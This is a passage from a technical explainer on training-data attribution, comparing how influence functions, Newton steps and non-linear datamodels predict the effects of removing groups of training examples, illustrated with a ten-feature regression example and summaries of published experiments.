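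All four groups play equivalent roles, so a fair method gives them equal scores. Every pair then has the same sum, and the LDS is undefined because all the predictions are tied. Unequal scores cannot place both successful pairs above both failing pairs, because the successful pairs $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ contain the same four groups as the two failing pairs and therefore have the same total score.

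The ten-feature model has a similar defect. By symmetry, all hundred training points have the same influence score, so every subset of fifty has the same total score. But the test prediction after refitting ranges from 4.55, when the fifty points cover only five features, to 8.33, when they cover all ten evenly.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, who wrote the tensor-network paper, propose a datamodel that can represent such combinations. Let $z_j$ be 1 if group $j$ is in the training set and 0 if it is not. One version of their model predicts the outcome as a sum of $R$ products,

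$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j),$$

where $d$ is the number of groups. Multiplication lets the effect of one group depend on which others are present. A small $R$ keeps the number of parameters to $2dR$, although there are $2^d$ possible training sets. A second version, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices instead of single numbers.

To test these models, the researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to carry out chains of additions. The training data included 24 optional groups. Each question required two facts from these groups, and three interchangeable groups taught each fact. The researchers fitted every datamodel to the results of training runs on 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets, then tested it on 256 new ones. The linear datamodel reached an $R^2$, measured against the line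 $y=x$, of 0.33, and the best non-linear model without a tensor network reached 0.74. The sum of products reached 0.91 and the tensor train 0.93.

Removing all three groups that taught a required fact was harder to predict. The root-mean-square error in the log-probability of the right answer was 2.74 for the linear datamodel and 1.40 for the tensor train. An error of 1.40 puts the predicted probability off by a factor of about four, so a model that predicts random subsets well can be quite inaccurate on a targeted removal.

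A smaller task with eight groups shows how the LDS can conceal the advantage of a non-linear model. Heidari and colleagues reduced each fitted datamodel to one score per group, its Shapley value, which averages the group's contribution over all the orders in which the groups could join the training set. On the same refits, they compared the LDS of these scores with the Spearman correlation of the datamodel's direct predictions:

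| Datamodel | LDS from summed scores | Correlation of direct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.738 |
| Tensor train | 0.358 | 0.697 |

The non-linear models would seem barely better than the linear one if judged by the LDS alone. A low LDS is therefore ambiguous, because the attribution scores may be poor or the effects may not be additive.

Heidari and colleagues designed these tasks to contain strong interactions, and the gain was smaller in a more ordinary setting. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on different combinations of ten groups of documents, $R^2$ was 0.58 for the linear datamodel and 0.67 for a single tensor-network model. They compared only datamodels fitted to the results of refitting, so the experiments don't show whether tensor networks predict better than influence functions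 or TRAK. The results also don't contradict the near-perfect linear predictions for CIFAR-10, because a random half of 50,000 photographs will nearly always keep some of each kind, whereas a random selection from a few groups can easily lose every source of a fact.

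## How does the choice of removed examples change the result?

An attribution method can predict the effect of removing one group of examples almost exactly and be wrong by a factor of eleven for another group of the same size. The difference depends on the remaining data. Refitting hardly changes the model when the remaining examples resemble the removed ones, but when they don't, the model loses the data that constrained part of it.

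The ten-feature model shows both cases. Suppose that an experimenter removes ten of its hundred points, either one from each feature or all ten from a single feature. Every point has the same score, $-1/121$, so the influence function predicts a change of $-10/121$ in the test prediction both times. Refitting gives very different answers:

| Ten points removed | Test prediction, predicted | Test prediction, actual | Self-loss, predicted | Self-loss, actual |
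|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per feature | −0.0826 | −0.0909 | 0.0075 | 0.0087 |
| All from one feature | −0.0826 | −0.909 | 0.0751 | 4.96 |

In the scattered case, every parameter falls only from 10/11 to 9/10 because nine points remain for its feature. In the clustered case, one feature has no points left, so the penalty reduces its parameter to zero.

The predicted self-loss only partly captures the difference between the two groups. Its formula includes the terms for pairs of points from the same feature, so the predicted effect of removing the cluster is ten times that of removing the scattered group. The actual ratio is about 570, and the prediction for the cluster is too small by a factor of 66.

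The error builds up slowly and then very fast. When $j$ of a feature's ten points go, the actual effect on the test prediction is $11/(11-j)$ times the predicted one. That is 1.8 times for five points, 5.5 times for nine and 11 times for ten. Koh and colleagues derived a general version for a linear classifier that loses $k$ identical copies of one training point $x$. Apart from the error of a Newton step, which was small on most of their datasets,

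$$\text{actual effect}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{predicted effect}}{1-k\,\phi''\,x^\top H^{-1}x},$$

where $\phi''$ is the curvature of the loss at that point. The denominator measures how much of the curvature in the direction of $x$ survives the removal. For the cluster of ten it is $1-10/11$, or $1/11$.

A random group rarely contains all or nearly all of one feature's points. Ten points drawn at random from the hundred include one from each feature on average, and removing them changes the test prediction by −0.100 on average, so the influence function underestimates the size of the change by about 17 per cent. Ten random points all come from the same feature about once in 1.7 trillion draws. Even removing a random half of the data, as is common in tests of the LDS, removes every point of some feature only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Refitting without each of a few hundred small random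 groups therefore shows almost nothing about the effect of removing a cluster.

Koh and colleagues also built two artificial datasets on which the influence function ranks groups poorly. The first has repeated points on two perpendicular axes. They adjusted the points' distances from the origin so that the factor in the formula grew quickly on one axis and slowly on the other, which meant that a small predicted effect no longer implied a small actual effect. For the second, they drew 120 points in 60 dimensions and picked the 120 pairs for which the influence function and the Newton step disagreed most about which way the parameters would move. They then constructed a test point to make this disagreement affect the predictions, and for some pairs the two estimates had opposite signs. The second case is contrived, but it shows that the predictions are not guaranteed in general to get the order,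 or even the sign, right.

### Recipes for coherent groups

For their experiments on real data, Koh and colleagues tried to make influence functions as inaccurate as possible. They wanted groups that were coherent, meaning that their members resembled each other in some way, and that would change the model substantially when removed. On each dataset they set 100 group sizes, evenly spaced from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training set, and built one group of each size by each of these recipes:

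- Shared feature value: pick one feature and one training example at random, then take the examples whose values on that feature are closest to the chosen example's.
- Feature cluster: cluster the training set by its features, pick at random one of the clusters that are large enough, and draw the group at random from inside it.
- Gradient cluster: do the same, but represent each example by the gradient of its loss.
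- Single class: pick at random a class that is large enough and draw the group at random from it.
- Fully random: draw the group from the whole training set.

Grouping examples by their gradients puts together those that push the parameters in similar directions. Two emails with nearly the same words would fall into the same feature cluster even if only one were labeled "spam", but their gradients would point in roughly opposite directions.

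For both kinds of cluster, they used k-means to divide the data into a chosen number of clusters (4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128). They also used hierarchical clustering, in which the number and sizes of the clusters depend on the data. With four clusters, at least one must contain at least a quarter of the training set, so even the largest group could be drawn from a single cluster.

Drawing a group of preset size from a cluster, instead of removing the whole cluster, gives every recipe the same range of group sizes. Otherwise a recipe that produced larger clusters would look harder simply because it removed more data. But part of the cluster usually stays in the training set, which makes the test milder than removing an entire source, such as every record from one hospital. In the ten-feature model, leaving one of the ten points behind cuts the error factor from 11 to 5.5.

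Two more recipes choose examples with a large predicted effect on the loss of one test point, one taking positive effects and the other negative. Koh and colleagues used six test points, the three with the highest loss and three random ones. Group size and average influence are hard to separate here. If every group came from the very top of the ranking, larger groups would always have lower average influence, because a group of 5,000 includes examples much further down the list than a group of 50.

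They dealt with this by sampling in three stages. For the 20,000 diabetic patients, the stages work out as follows:

| Stage | Number of groups | Group size | Drawn at random from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 50 to 500 | the top 750 patients |
| 2 | 33 | 50 to 2,000 | the top 3,000 |
| 3 | 34 | 50 to 5,000 | the top 7,500 |

A group of about 50 patients can come from the top 750, with a high average influence, or from the top 7,500, with a much lower one. Both kinds of small group can then be compared with large groups. Across six test points and two signs, this recipe gives 1,200 groups, while the other five recipes give 500 in total. So most of the 1,700 groups on each dataset were chosen for their predicted effects on some test point.

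### How the spread of effects changes a correlation

A correlation depends on the groups as well as on the method. Suppose that each actual effect equals the predicted effect plus an independent error. If the predicted effects have standard deviation $s_p$ and the errors $s_e$, Pearson's correlation is

$$r=\frac{s_p}{\sqrt{s_p^2+s_e^2}} .$$

The correlation between predicted and actual effects is 0.89 when the predicted effects have a standard deviation of 1 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. This assumes the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions. If the experimenter chooses groups whose predicted effects have a standard deviation of only 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.45, although the errors are just as large.

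Varying the group size can easily widen the spread of effects. Suppose we remove groups of two to ten points from the ten-feature model's training data, with one group of each size scattered over different features and another taken from a single feature. Across these eighteen groups, the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the test prediction is 0.88. But the influence function predicts the same effect for both groups of a given size, and its predictions only increase with the number of points removed. A method that scores 0.88 this way would not help someone compare suppliers who all provided the same amount of data.

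Two sets of naturally occurring groups fit this pattern. Koh and colleagues removed the examples labelled by each of the 28 rules in their chemical-disease data, and found a Spearman correlation of 1 between predicted and actual effects on total test loss. Rules that labelled more sentences had larger effects. They also removed the sentence pairs that each of 380 crowdworkers had written for another dataset. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence, and the correlations were lower, from 0.77 to 0.86. Group size may not explain the gap, because the two datasets differ in many other ways, but a high correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy when size alone would produce much of it. Reporting the correlation separately for groups of similar size would show how much of it depends on size.

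Pooling groups chosen in different ways can also lower the correlation between predicted and actual effects. Rubinstein and Hopkins refitted several logistic regressions without random or clustered groups of 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training set. For a regression that distinguishes cats from dogs, the relationship between predicted and actual effects varied so much with how the groups were chosen that the influence function did not rank the groups correctly. They could have missed this if they had chosen groups in only one way.

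The choice of removed examples also complicates a well-known result about neural networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi trained a small convolutional network on a tenth of the MNIST digits. For each of several high-loss test images, they measured the effect of individually removing the 100 training images with the highest influence scores, then did the same for 100 training images at the 30th percentile of the scores. When they trained the network with weight decay, a form of regularisation, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were consistently significant for the top images, though the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across individual test images. The correlations were much lower for the images at the 30th percentile.

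Basu and colleagues' experiment shows that influence scores are of little use for ordering examples in the middle of the list. It doesn't establish their conclusion that influence estimates are precise only for the most influential examples. As they noted, the scores at the 30th percentile are smaller and vary less. The formula above predicts a lower correlation for such a narrow range even if the estimates are just as accurate. Comparing the average absolute error of the two sets would help to show whether the estimates at the 30th percentile are less accurate or the narrow range alone explains the lower correlation.

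Correlations from different experiments are not directly comparable when the experiments choose the removed examples differently. Basu and colleagues used the top 40 training examples for their larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the top 16.6 per cent for a tiny network trained on flower measurements. These selections tend to give a higher correlation than a random sample of training examples would, if the top scores are more spread out than those in the random sample.

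### Searching for the most influential group

The most demanding choice is the group of a given size whose removal changes the result most. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) call this group the Most Influential Set in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, which examines whether the conclusions of economic studies depend on a handful of observations. Refitting the model without each possible group in turn is infeasible even for small studies.

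Broderick and colleagues' shortcut is to compute an influence score for every observation and refit once without the $k$ highest-scoring ones. In a Mexican trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households), they found that removing one of about 16,500 households changes the sign of the estimated effect on profit. Removing 15 changes the sign and makes the new result statistically significant. They attribute this fragility to effects that are weak compared with the noise in the data, and it can occur without gross outliers or a badly specified model.

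If the sign flips after the refit, the conclusion is fragile, however crude the scores used to choose the removed examples, but if it doesn't flip, a more damaging group may still exist. Ruling out such a group would be valuable because the result would then withstand the removal of any small part of the population, as *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) points out. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023), Freund and Hopkins found that ruling one out is much harder than finding influential groups, especially for regressions with three or more dimensions.

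Attribution scores can miss the group whose removal changes the result most because of masking, in which one example hides the influence of another. Suppose a thousand points at $x=1$ or $x=-1$ lie exactly on the line $y=-x$, and two more points lie at $x=y=1000$. A line through the origin fitted to all of them has a slope of 0.999. Removing one of the distant points only lowers the slope to 0.998, because the other still keeps it close to 1. Removing both lowers it to −1. The two separate effects add up to a drop of about 0.002, but the actual drop is 1.999.

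In this case the two points still have the highest scores, so an analyst who refitted without them would discover the problem. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for plausible datasets where the ranking fails as well. Each of their three examples has a thousand ordinary points and either one or ten unusual ones, and removing the unusual points flips the sign of the slope. They compared influence scores with the exact effects of removing each point alone, and with a greedy search that removes the point with the largest exact effect, refits, and repeats:

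| Unusual points | Slope with all data | Slope without them | Top influence scores | Top exact single effects | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | about 1 | about −1 | no flip | flip | flip |
| Ten points far to the right, with a downward trend of their own | 0.52 | −0.99 | no flip | no flip | flip |
| Ten points beside a main group that has almost no variation in $x$ | 7.40 | −1.04 | no flip | no flip | flip |

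The influence function misses the single outlier because the outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual, the gap between the point and the line, is very small. Huang and colleagues proved that the outlier's score shrinks towards zero as it moves further away, while the scores of other points may not. Using the exact effect of removing each point alone corrects for this, but it fails when ten unusual points mask each other. In that case, selecting points by either score gives a mixture of ordinary and unusual points.

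Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, describe two ways in which exact single effects can mislead. One is amplification, where a group does more than the sum of its members. For $c$ identical points with leverage $h$ each, they proved that removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. In the ten-feature model $h=1/11$ and $c=10$, so the cluster should have 100 times the effect of a single point, and it does: 0.909 against 0.00909. The other is cancellation, where the removal of one point undoes part of the effect of removing another. Taking the two points with the largest single effects can then change the model less than taking just the first.

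The greedy search handles many of these cases because it updates the effects after each removal. In the ten-feature model, all hundred points start with the same effect. Once one is removed, each of the other nine points for that feature has an effect of $-1/90$ on the test prediction, while points for other features stay at $-1/110$. The search therefore removes those nine as well, which gives the group of ten whose removal changes the prediction most. Hu and colleagues found that updating the scores also gave larger average effects at every group size they tried for a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network (averaged over five trained models). However, the search has to refit the model after each removal, which quickly becomes impractical for large models.

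However, a greedy search cannot take back an early choice. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with only five points. The point with the largest single effect is not among the three whose joint removal flattens the line, so the search goes wrong at the first step. To see how often this matters in real data, they developed a fast method that finds the best group exactly for a regression with one coefficient of interest. Let $x_i$ be the explanatory variable, after subtracting what the other variables explain, and $r_i$ the residual. Removing a group $S$ lowers the coefficient by exactly

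$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}.$$

An influence function has the same numerator but divides by the sum of $x_i^2$ over all the data. For the two distant points above, it divides by 2,001,000 instead of 1,000.

The method begins with a guess $\eta$ for the largest possible drop. A group beats the guess if

$$\sum_{i\in S}\left(x_i r_i+\eta x_i^2\right)\;>\;\eta\sum_{\text{all }i}x_i^2 .$$

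The left side is now a plain sum, so the best candidate group is the $k$ points with the highest values of $x_i r_i+\eta x_i^2$. The group's actual drop becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the group no longer changes. Konrad and Kuschnig proved that the final group is the best of its size. In simulations with up to a million points, the method needed at most six rounds.

They applied it to seven microcredit trials and compared the exact groups with greedy ones. The greedy search often came close to the largest possible effect while choosing different observations. In the Mongolian trial, though, one early choice made it fall short in one direction, and the gap widened as the groups grew. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found no realistic dataset on which the exact greedy search failed. The two results are compatible, since Huang and colleagues tested only whether removing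 at most 1 per cent of the data could flip a sign, and many different groups may do that. An approximate answer is often enough to assess robustness, but identifying the responsible records also requires finding the right group.

No comparable exact method exists for deep networks, where the effect of a removal does not reduce to such a ratio. Researchers instead compare how much the model suffers when they remove the groups that different methods choose. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) took test examples that a network classified correctly, removed the training examples that each method selected, retrained from scratch and counted how many of those test examples the new network got wrong. Their own methods choose training examples one at a time, taking account of those already chosen, because taking the top scores ignores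 interactions between examples. On pictures of clothing, removing these groups caused more errors than removing those chosen by any additive method, at every group size. On CIFAR-10, the additive method TRAK came very close, and on a language task, an influence function tended to do better for small groups.

Tailor and colleagues let every method choose only from training examples of the same class as the test example, so that no method could gain just by favouring that class. They acknowledge that this restriction may have made their own methods look better. The test also rewards a method only for finding a group whose removal does damage. A method could do best on the test even if it predicted the size of the damage badly or, like theirs, didn't predict a change in loss at all.

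## How accurate are the predictions for logistic regression?

Logistic regression is one of the easiest models on which to test an influence function. With a penalty on the parameters, the training loss has a single minimum, so refitting on the same data gives the same model. Any gap between predicted and actual effects therefore comes from the method. Koh and Liang found that the two matched closely when they removed single MNIST images. Koh and colleagues tested the much larger change of removing a quarter of the training set, and knew of no earlier experiments at that scale. They found that influence functions usually ranked groups by effect in nearly the right order, even when the predicted sizes of the effects were badly wrong.

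### Datasets and refits

Koh and colleagues used six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | $\lambda/n$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict readmission to hospital | 20,000 | 127 | 0.00022 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Detect spam emails | 4,137 | 3,289 | 0.0010 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish in photographs | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 0.0010 | 92.1% |
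| CDR | Decide whether a sentence says that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 0.00010 | 67.4% |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether two sentences agree, contradict each other or neither | 392,702 | 600 | 0.00010 | 50.4% |

The fifth column gives the strength of the penalty relative to the number of examples. Koh and colleagues tried ten values between 0.0001 and 0.1 and kept the one with the best accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. For CDR, where positive examples are rare, they instead used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed positives and false alarms. CDR and MultiNLI got the weakest penalty tried, so a wider search might have chosen an even weaker one. The ten-feature model has $\lambda/n=0.01$, a stronger penalty than for any dataset here except Dogfish.

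On each dataset except MultiNLI, they removed about 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training set. They chose most of the groups to be coherent or influential. MNIST had about 60 fewer groups, because a single digit makes up only about a tenth of the images. They refitted the model once for each group, about 8,400 times in all, and used the same refits to measure test prediction, test loss and self-loss.

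The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in all fourteen comparisons (test prediction on four datasets, test loss and self-loss on five each). If the predicted and actual effects were jointly normal, these correlations would mean that the influence function ordered 86 to 96 per cent of pairs of groups correctly.

The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate, with large absolute and relative errors. Predicted effects usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups whose removal lowers the test loss. Pregibon noted in 1981 that influence estimates tend to be conservative. Koh and colleagues suggest that a predicted effect could serve as an approximate lower bound on the actual one. That could help with finding harmful or important data, but deleting a batch of records safely requires an upper bound.

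### Regularisation and the choice of test point

Koh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a range of regularisation strengths on Diabetes, Enron, Dogfish and a tenth of MNIST. Stronger regularisation reduced the errors and generally raised the correlation for all three quantities.

The ten-feature model shows how a stronger penalty can improve the ranking as well as the sizes. The influence function predicts the same effect on the test prediction for ten points from one feature as for ten points from different features. The table shows how many times larger the actual effects are:

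| Penalty $\lambda$ | Ten points from different features | Ten points from one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 101 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 2 |

As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the two factors become more alike, so groups with similar predictions also have more similar actual effects. But raising $\lambda$ to get better attributions also changes the model and may make it less accurate.

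In *Newfluence*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on regularisation when they removed single points. They generated artificial datasets with 250, 500 or 1,000 examples and twice as many features, then compared predicted and actual changes in the loss on 100 new test points. They scored the predicted rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The score was 1 with strong regularisation and 0.88 with weak regularisation, where 94 per cent of the pairs were in the right order.

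The predicted sizes of the effects were far less accurate with weak regularisation. Zou and colleagues proved that, up to a small error, the influence function's prediction for each point equals the actual effect multiplied by $1-h$, where $h$ is the point's leverage. Their figures imply an average leverage of about 0.69 under weak regularisation, so the predicted effects were on average about 31 per cent of the actual ones. Under strong regularisation, they were about 95 per cent. A method can therefore rank single points well and still underestimate a typical effect by more than two thirds.

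The choice of test point mattered less for the ranking. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, predicted and actual effects on the test prediction correlated well both for the test point with the highest loss and for points between the 40th and 60th percentiles of loss.

### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also removed naturally occurring groups from CDR and MultiNLI. The CDR training labels came from 28 labelling functions, rules that other researchers had derived from people's written explanations of their decisions. Each rule either labels a sentence or leaves it unlabelled. If several rules labelled the same sentence, the training set contained one copy for each rule, and the copies shared a total weight of 1. Removing one rule's copies therefore removed only part of the weight of any sentence that other rules had labelled. This may have made the effects of removal easier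 to predict, because influence functions are most accurate for small changes in weight.

Koh and colleagues refit the model once for each rule and found a Spearman correlation of 1 between the predicted and actual effects on total test loss. Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but rules with a higher share of correct labels did not, even among only positive or only negative rules. The researchers suggest that people who write such rules focus on coverage, the share of sentences a rule labels.

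The evidence for this advice is limited. Each rule gives labels of only one class, so removing a rule with high coverage changes the balance between the two classes. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this shift explains at least part of the link between coverage and influence, and they do not claim the link is causal.

For the MultiNLI dataset, 380 crowdworkers were given sentences and wrote new ones that agreed with them, contradicted them or did neither. Koh and colleagues refitted the model once without each worker's examples. The correlation between predicted and actual effects on test loss ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. Assuming normality as before, this means that about 79 to 84 per cent of pairs of workers were ranked in the right order. That is accurate enough to decide whose work to inspect first, but it is a weak basis for paying two workers different amounts.

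The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9 per cent of the training data, and had a large negative influence, meaning that the method predicted a lower test loss without those examples. Koh and colleagues report that a refit confirmed this prediction, but they describe the direction of the effect inconsistently. They write in the main text that removing the examples made overall test performance worse, and in the appendix that the worker had lowered performance on many genres. Only the second description fits a negative influence as they define it, so "worse" may be a mistake.

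This worker's examples improved the model on fiction, although the worker had contributed about equally to every genre. Most other workers' examples also helped the model on one set of genres and hurt it on another. Some helped on genres such as fiction and face-to-face conversation and hurt on genres such as travel and government, while others did the reverse.

These findings about workers may not carry over to better models, because a worker whose examples make a simple model less accurate might make a stronger one more accurate. Koh and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which discards word order, and their model was right only 50.4 per cent of the time on a task with three possible answers. A neural network that the dataset's creators trained as a baseline reached 64.7 per cent.

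### Ranking groups of the same size

Each of the fourteen correlations on constructed groups pools many kinds of group, and the largest group is a hundred times the size of the smallest. Differences in size may therefore account for some of the agreement. This concern applies especially to self-loss, which is summed over the removed examples and so tends to change more when more are removed.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, avoided the problem by comparing groups of the same size. They trained a logistic regression on Dogfish and predicted how removing each of 100 random groups would change the loss on each of 100 test examples. They scored each test example separately and reported the median:

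| Share of training set removed | Spearman correlation | $R^2$ against $y=x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.988 | 0.901 |
| 30% | 0.984 | 0.862 |

The influence function therefore ranked these groups very well, and differences in size did not contribute to this. An $R^2$ of 0.862 means the typical error was about 37 per cent of the standard deviation of the actual effects.

This test was easier than Koh and colleagues' in two ways. The removed groups were random, so they rarely included most of the examples of one kind. Choi and colleagues also compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of ordinary refits. The PBRF lowers the weight of the removed examples while penalising changes in the model's outputs and parameters. For a logistic regression, this amounts to a refit in which the penalty pulls the parameters towards their original values instead of towards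 zero. The pull in this experiment was 50 times as strong as the penalty used in training. Since influence functions are more accurate under stronger regularisation, their predictions would probably have matched ordinary refits of the same model less closely.

In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) retrained models from scratch after removing groups of similar examples, which they chose to make the test hard. They measured the change in average test loss for six combinations of dataset and model. The influence function's ranking of the groups correlated strongly with the refit results for logistic regression on MNIST, but the correlation was near zero for the harder combinations. Several of the six models were neural networks, so the poor results do not show that the influence function fails to rank groups of similar examples for logistic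 regression.

In 2025, Rubinstein and Hopkins repeated much of Koh and colleagues' design on Dogfish, Enron and several new datasets, and again found that influence functions usually underestimate effects. For a model of film reviews with 512 features, the predicted effects on self-loss became less accurate as they used fewer training examples. The high correlations on Koh and colleagues' real datasets are good evidence that influence functions can rank groups in similar settings, but their artificial datasets show that influence functions can also rank groups poorly. Refitting without a few of the groups of interest would test the predictions directly.

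### What a refit of the last layer leaves out

All of these logistic regressions use fixed features. The Dogfish features come from a neural network trained on a large collection of photographs. Removing dog pictures and refitting the regression doesn't change that network, so the measured effect covers only the regression, which is the last step of a longer process. In CDR, Koh and colleagues selected 328 features using the full training set and kept them for every refit. Repeating the selection after each removal could have changed the model further, and their influence calculation doesn't account for that.

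Theory provides only limited reassurance about other datasets. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) derives bounds on how the errors grow for logistic regression with normally distributed features. The bounds apply when the number of removed examples and the number of features are both far below $\sqrt n$. None of the six datasets meets this condition. For Diabetes, $\sqrt n$ is about 141, but there are 127 features and the groups contain 50 to 5,000 patients. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar growth beyond that range, at least for random removals. But their bounds describe the size of the errors in the parameters, so they do not explain why influence functions rank real groups as well as they do.

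## Why are group effects underestimated, and what corrects it?

Influence functions underestimate group effects mainly because they keep the removed examples in the Hessian. Each training example contributes a gradient, which pulls the parameters in some direction, and curvature, which resists movement away from the minimum. Refitting without a group removes both, but the influence function removes only the gradient. It divides that gradient by the curvature of the full dataset, which includes the group's own, so the predicted movement is too small.

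A Newton step uses only the curvature that remains. If $H_S$ is the part of the Hessian that comes from the removed examples, the two estimates of the change in the parameters are

$$\Delta_{\text{inf}}=H^{-1}g,\qquad \Delta_{\text{Newton}}=(H-H_S)^{-1}g .$$

Removing all ten points of one feature from the ten-feature model lowers the curvature for that feature from 11 to 1. The summed gradient of those points is $-10/11$. The influence function predicts that the parameter will change by $-10/121$, while the Newton step predicts $-10/11$, which is exactly the change that refitting gives.

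Koh and colleagues used the Newton step to split the influence function's error into two parts:

$$\text{actual}-\text{influence}=(\text{actual}-\text{Newton})+(\text{Newton}-\text{influence}).$$

The first part arises because a Newton step fixes the curvature at its value for the original parameters, although it can change as the parameters move. With a squared loss the curvature is constant, so this part is zero. In logistic regression, an example's curvature is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so it shifts whenever the predictions do. For a group of $k$ examples, Koh and colleagues proved that the first part is at most

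$$\frac{n\,k^2\,C_f\,C_H\,C_\ell^2}{(\sigma_{\min}+\lambda)^3}.$$

Here $C_f$ bounds the slope of the measured quantity, $C_H$ bounds how fast the Hessian of one example's loss can change, $C_\ell$ is the length of the longest gradient, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty term.

They computed Newton steps for Diabetes, Enron, Dogfish and CDR. The first part of the error was very small, though larger on Diabetes than on the other datasets, so most of the influence function's error came from the second part. However, a Newton step requires a new inverse Hessian for every group, which took too much computation for MNIST and MultiNLI.

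### Removing copies of one point

The second part has a simple form when the group consists of $k$ copies of one point $x$. Let $\phi''$ be the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's output at that point. The copies contribute $H_S=k\phi''xx^\top$, and $g$ is a multiple of $x$. The Newton step is the $\Delta$ that solves

$$(H-k\phi''xx^\top)\,\Delta=g .$$

Try a multiple of the influence estimate, $\Delta=sH^{-1}g$. Since $g$ points along $x$, the left side becomes

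$$s\left(1-k\,\phi''x^\top H^{-1}x\right)g=s\,(1-kh)\,g,$$

where $h=\phi''x^\top H^{-1}x$ is the leverage of one copy. The equation therefore holds when $s=1/(1-kh)$. For ten points with leverage 1/11, this factor is 11.

Koh and colleagues proved that the factor lies between 1 and $1+\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty term. In the ten-feature model, $\sigma_{\max}=10$ and $\lambda=1$, so the cluster of ten reaches the upper limit.

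When data is added, influence functions overestimate the effect instead. An eleventh point for one feature would raise its parameter by $1/132$, but the influence function predicts $1/121$, because it leaves out the curvature that the new point adds. Koh and colleagues suggest that influence functions might therefore help to assess how vulnerable a model is to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training set. Overestimating the effect of those examples would make the assessment more cautious.

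### A bound for self-loss

Self-loss has similar limits for any group, whether or not its members are alike. Up to a remainder that involves third derivatives of the loss, Koh and colleagues showed that

$$\text{influence}\;\le\;\text{Newton}\;\le\;(1+u)\left(1+\tfrac u2\right)\text{influence},\qquad u=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\lambda}.$$

The lower limit explains why influence functions tend to underestimate the loss in leave-one-out cross-validation, a bias that earlier researchers had observed but not explained. In the ten-feature model, $u=10$, so the upper limit is $11\times6=66$. The actual self-loss effect of the cluster of ten is exactly 66 times the predicted one, so the cluster reaches this limit too.

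With a weaker penalty, the range becomes too wide to be useful. If $\sigma_{\max}$ were a thousand times $\lambda$, the Newton step could be anywhere from one to about half a million times the influence estimate. Koh and colleagues' real datasets had small $\lambda/\sigma_{\max}$, yet the points on their plots of predicted against actual self-loss followed a tight curve. The bound allows much worse rankings than they observed, so it doesn't explain the high correlations.

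### Wrong signs and wrong rankings

No such limits hold for test predictions. Removing curvature can change both how far and in which direction the parameters move, and the prediction at a test point may depend mostly on the part of that movement that the influence function gets wrong.

Suppose we remove all ten points of the first feature and five of the second. The influence function predicts changes of $-10/121$ and $-5/121$ in the two parameters, a ratio of 2 to 1. Refitting changes them by $-10/11$ and $-5/66$, a ratio of 12 to 1. For a test point with 1 on the first feature, −3 on the second and 0 elsewhere, the influence function predicts that the model's output will rise by 0.041, but refitting lowers it by 0.682.

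Koh and colleagues call this a rotation effect. If the influence function and the Newton step move the parameters in different directions, then for any two values, there is a test point where the first method predicts one value and the second predicts the other. Koh and colleagues used this fact to construct the test point for their 60-dimensional dataset.

A ranking can also fail without any rotation if the effects of different groups are scaled by different amounts. For example, one group might contain ten points from a single feature, and another twenty points, two from each feature. For a test point with 1 on every feature, the influence function predicts that removing these groups will cause changes of −0.083 and −0.165, which makes the second group appear twice as important. The actual changes are −0.909 and −0.202, so the first group has the larger effect. Koh and colleagues' dataset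 with repeated points on two axes relies on the same difference in scale.

### Rescaled influence functions

A rescaled influence function (RIF) includes part of the Newton correction but stays additive. Rubinstein and Hopkins compute the Newton step for removing each example alone and add up the results:

$$\Delta_{\text{RIF}}=\sum_{i\in S}(H-H_i)^{-1}g_i ,$$

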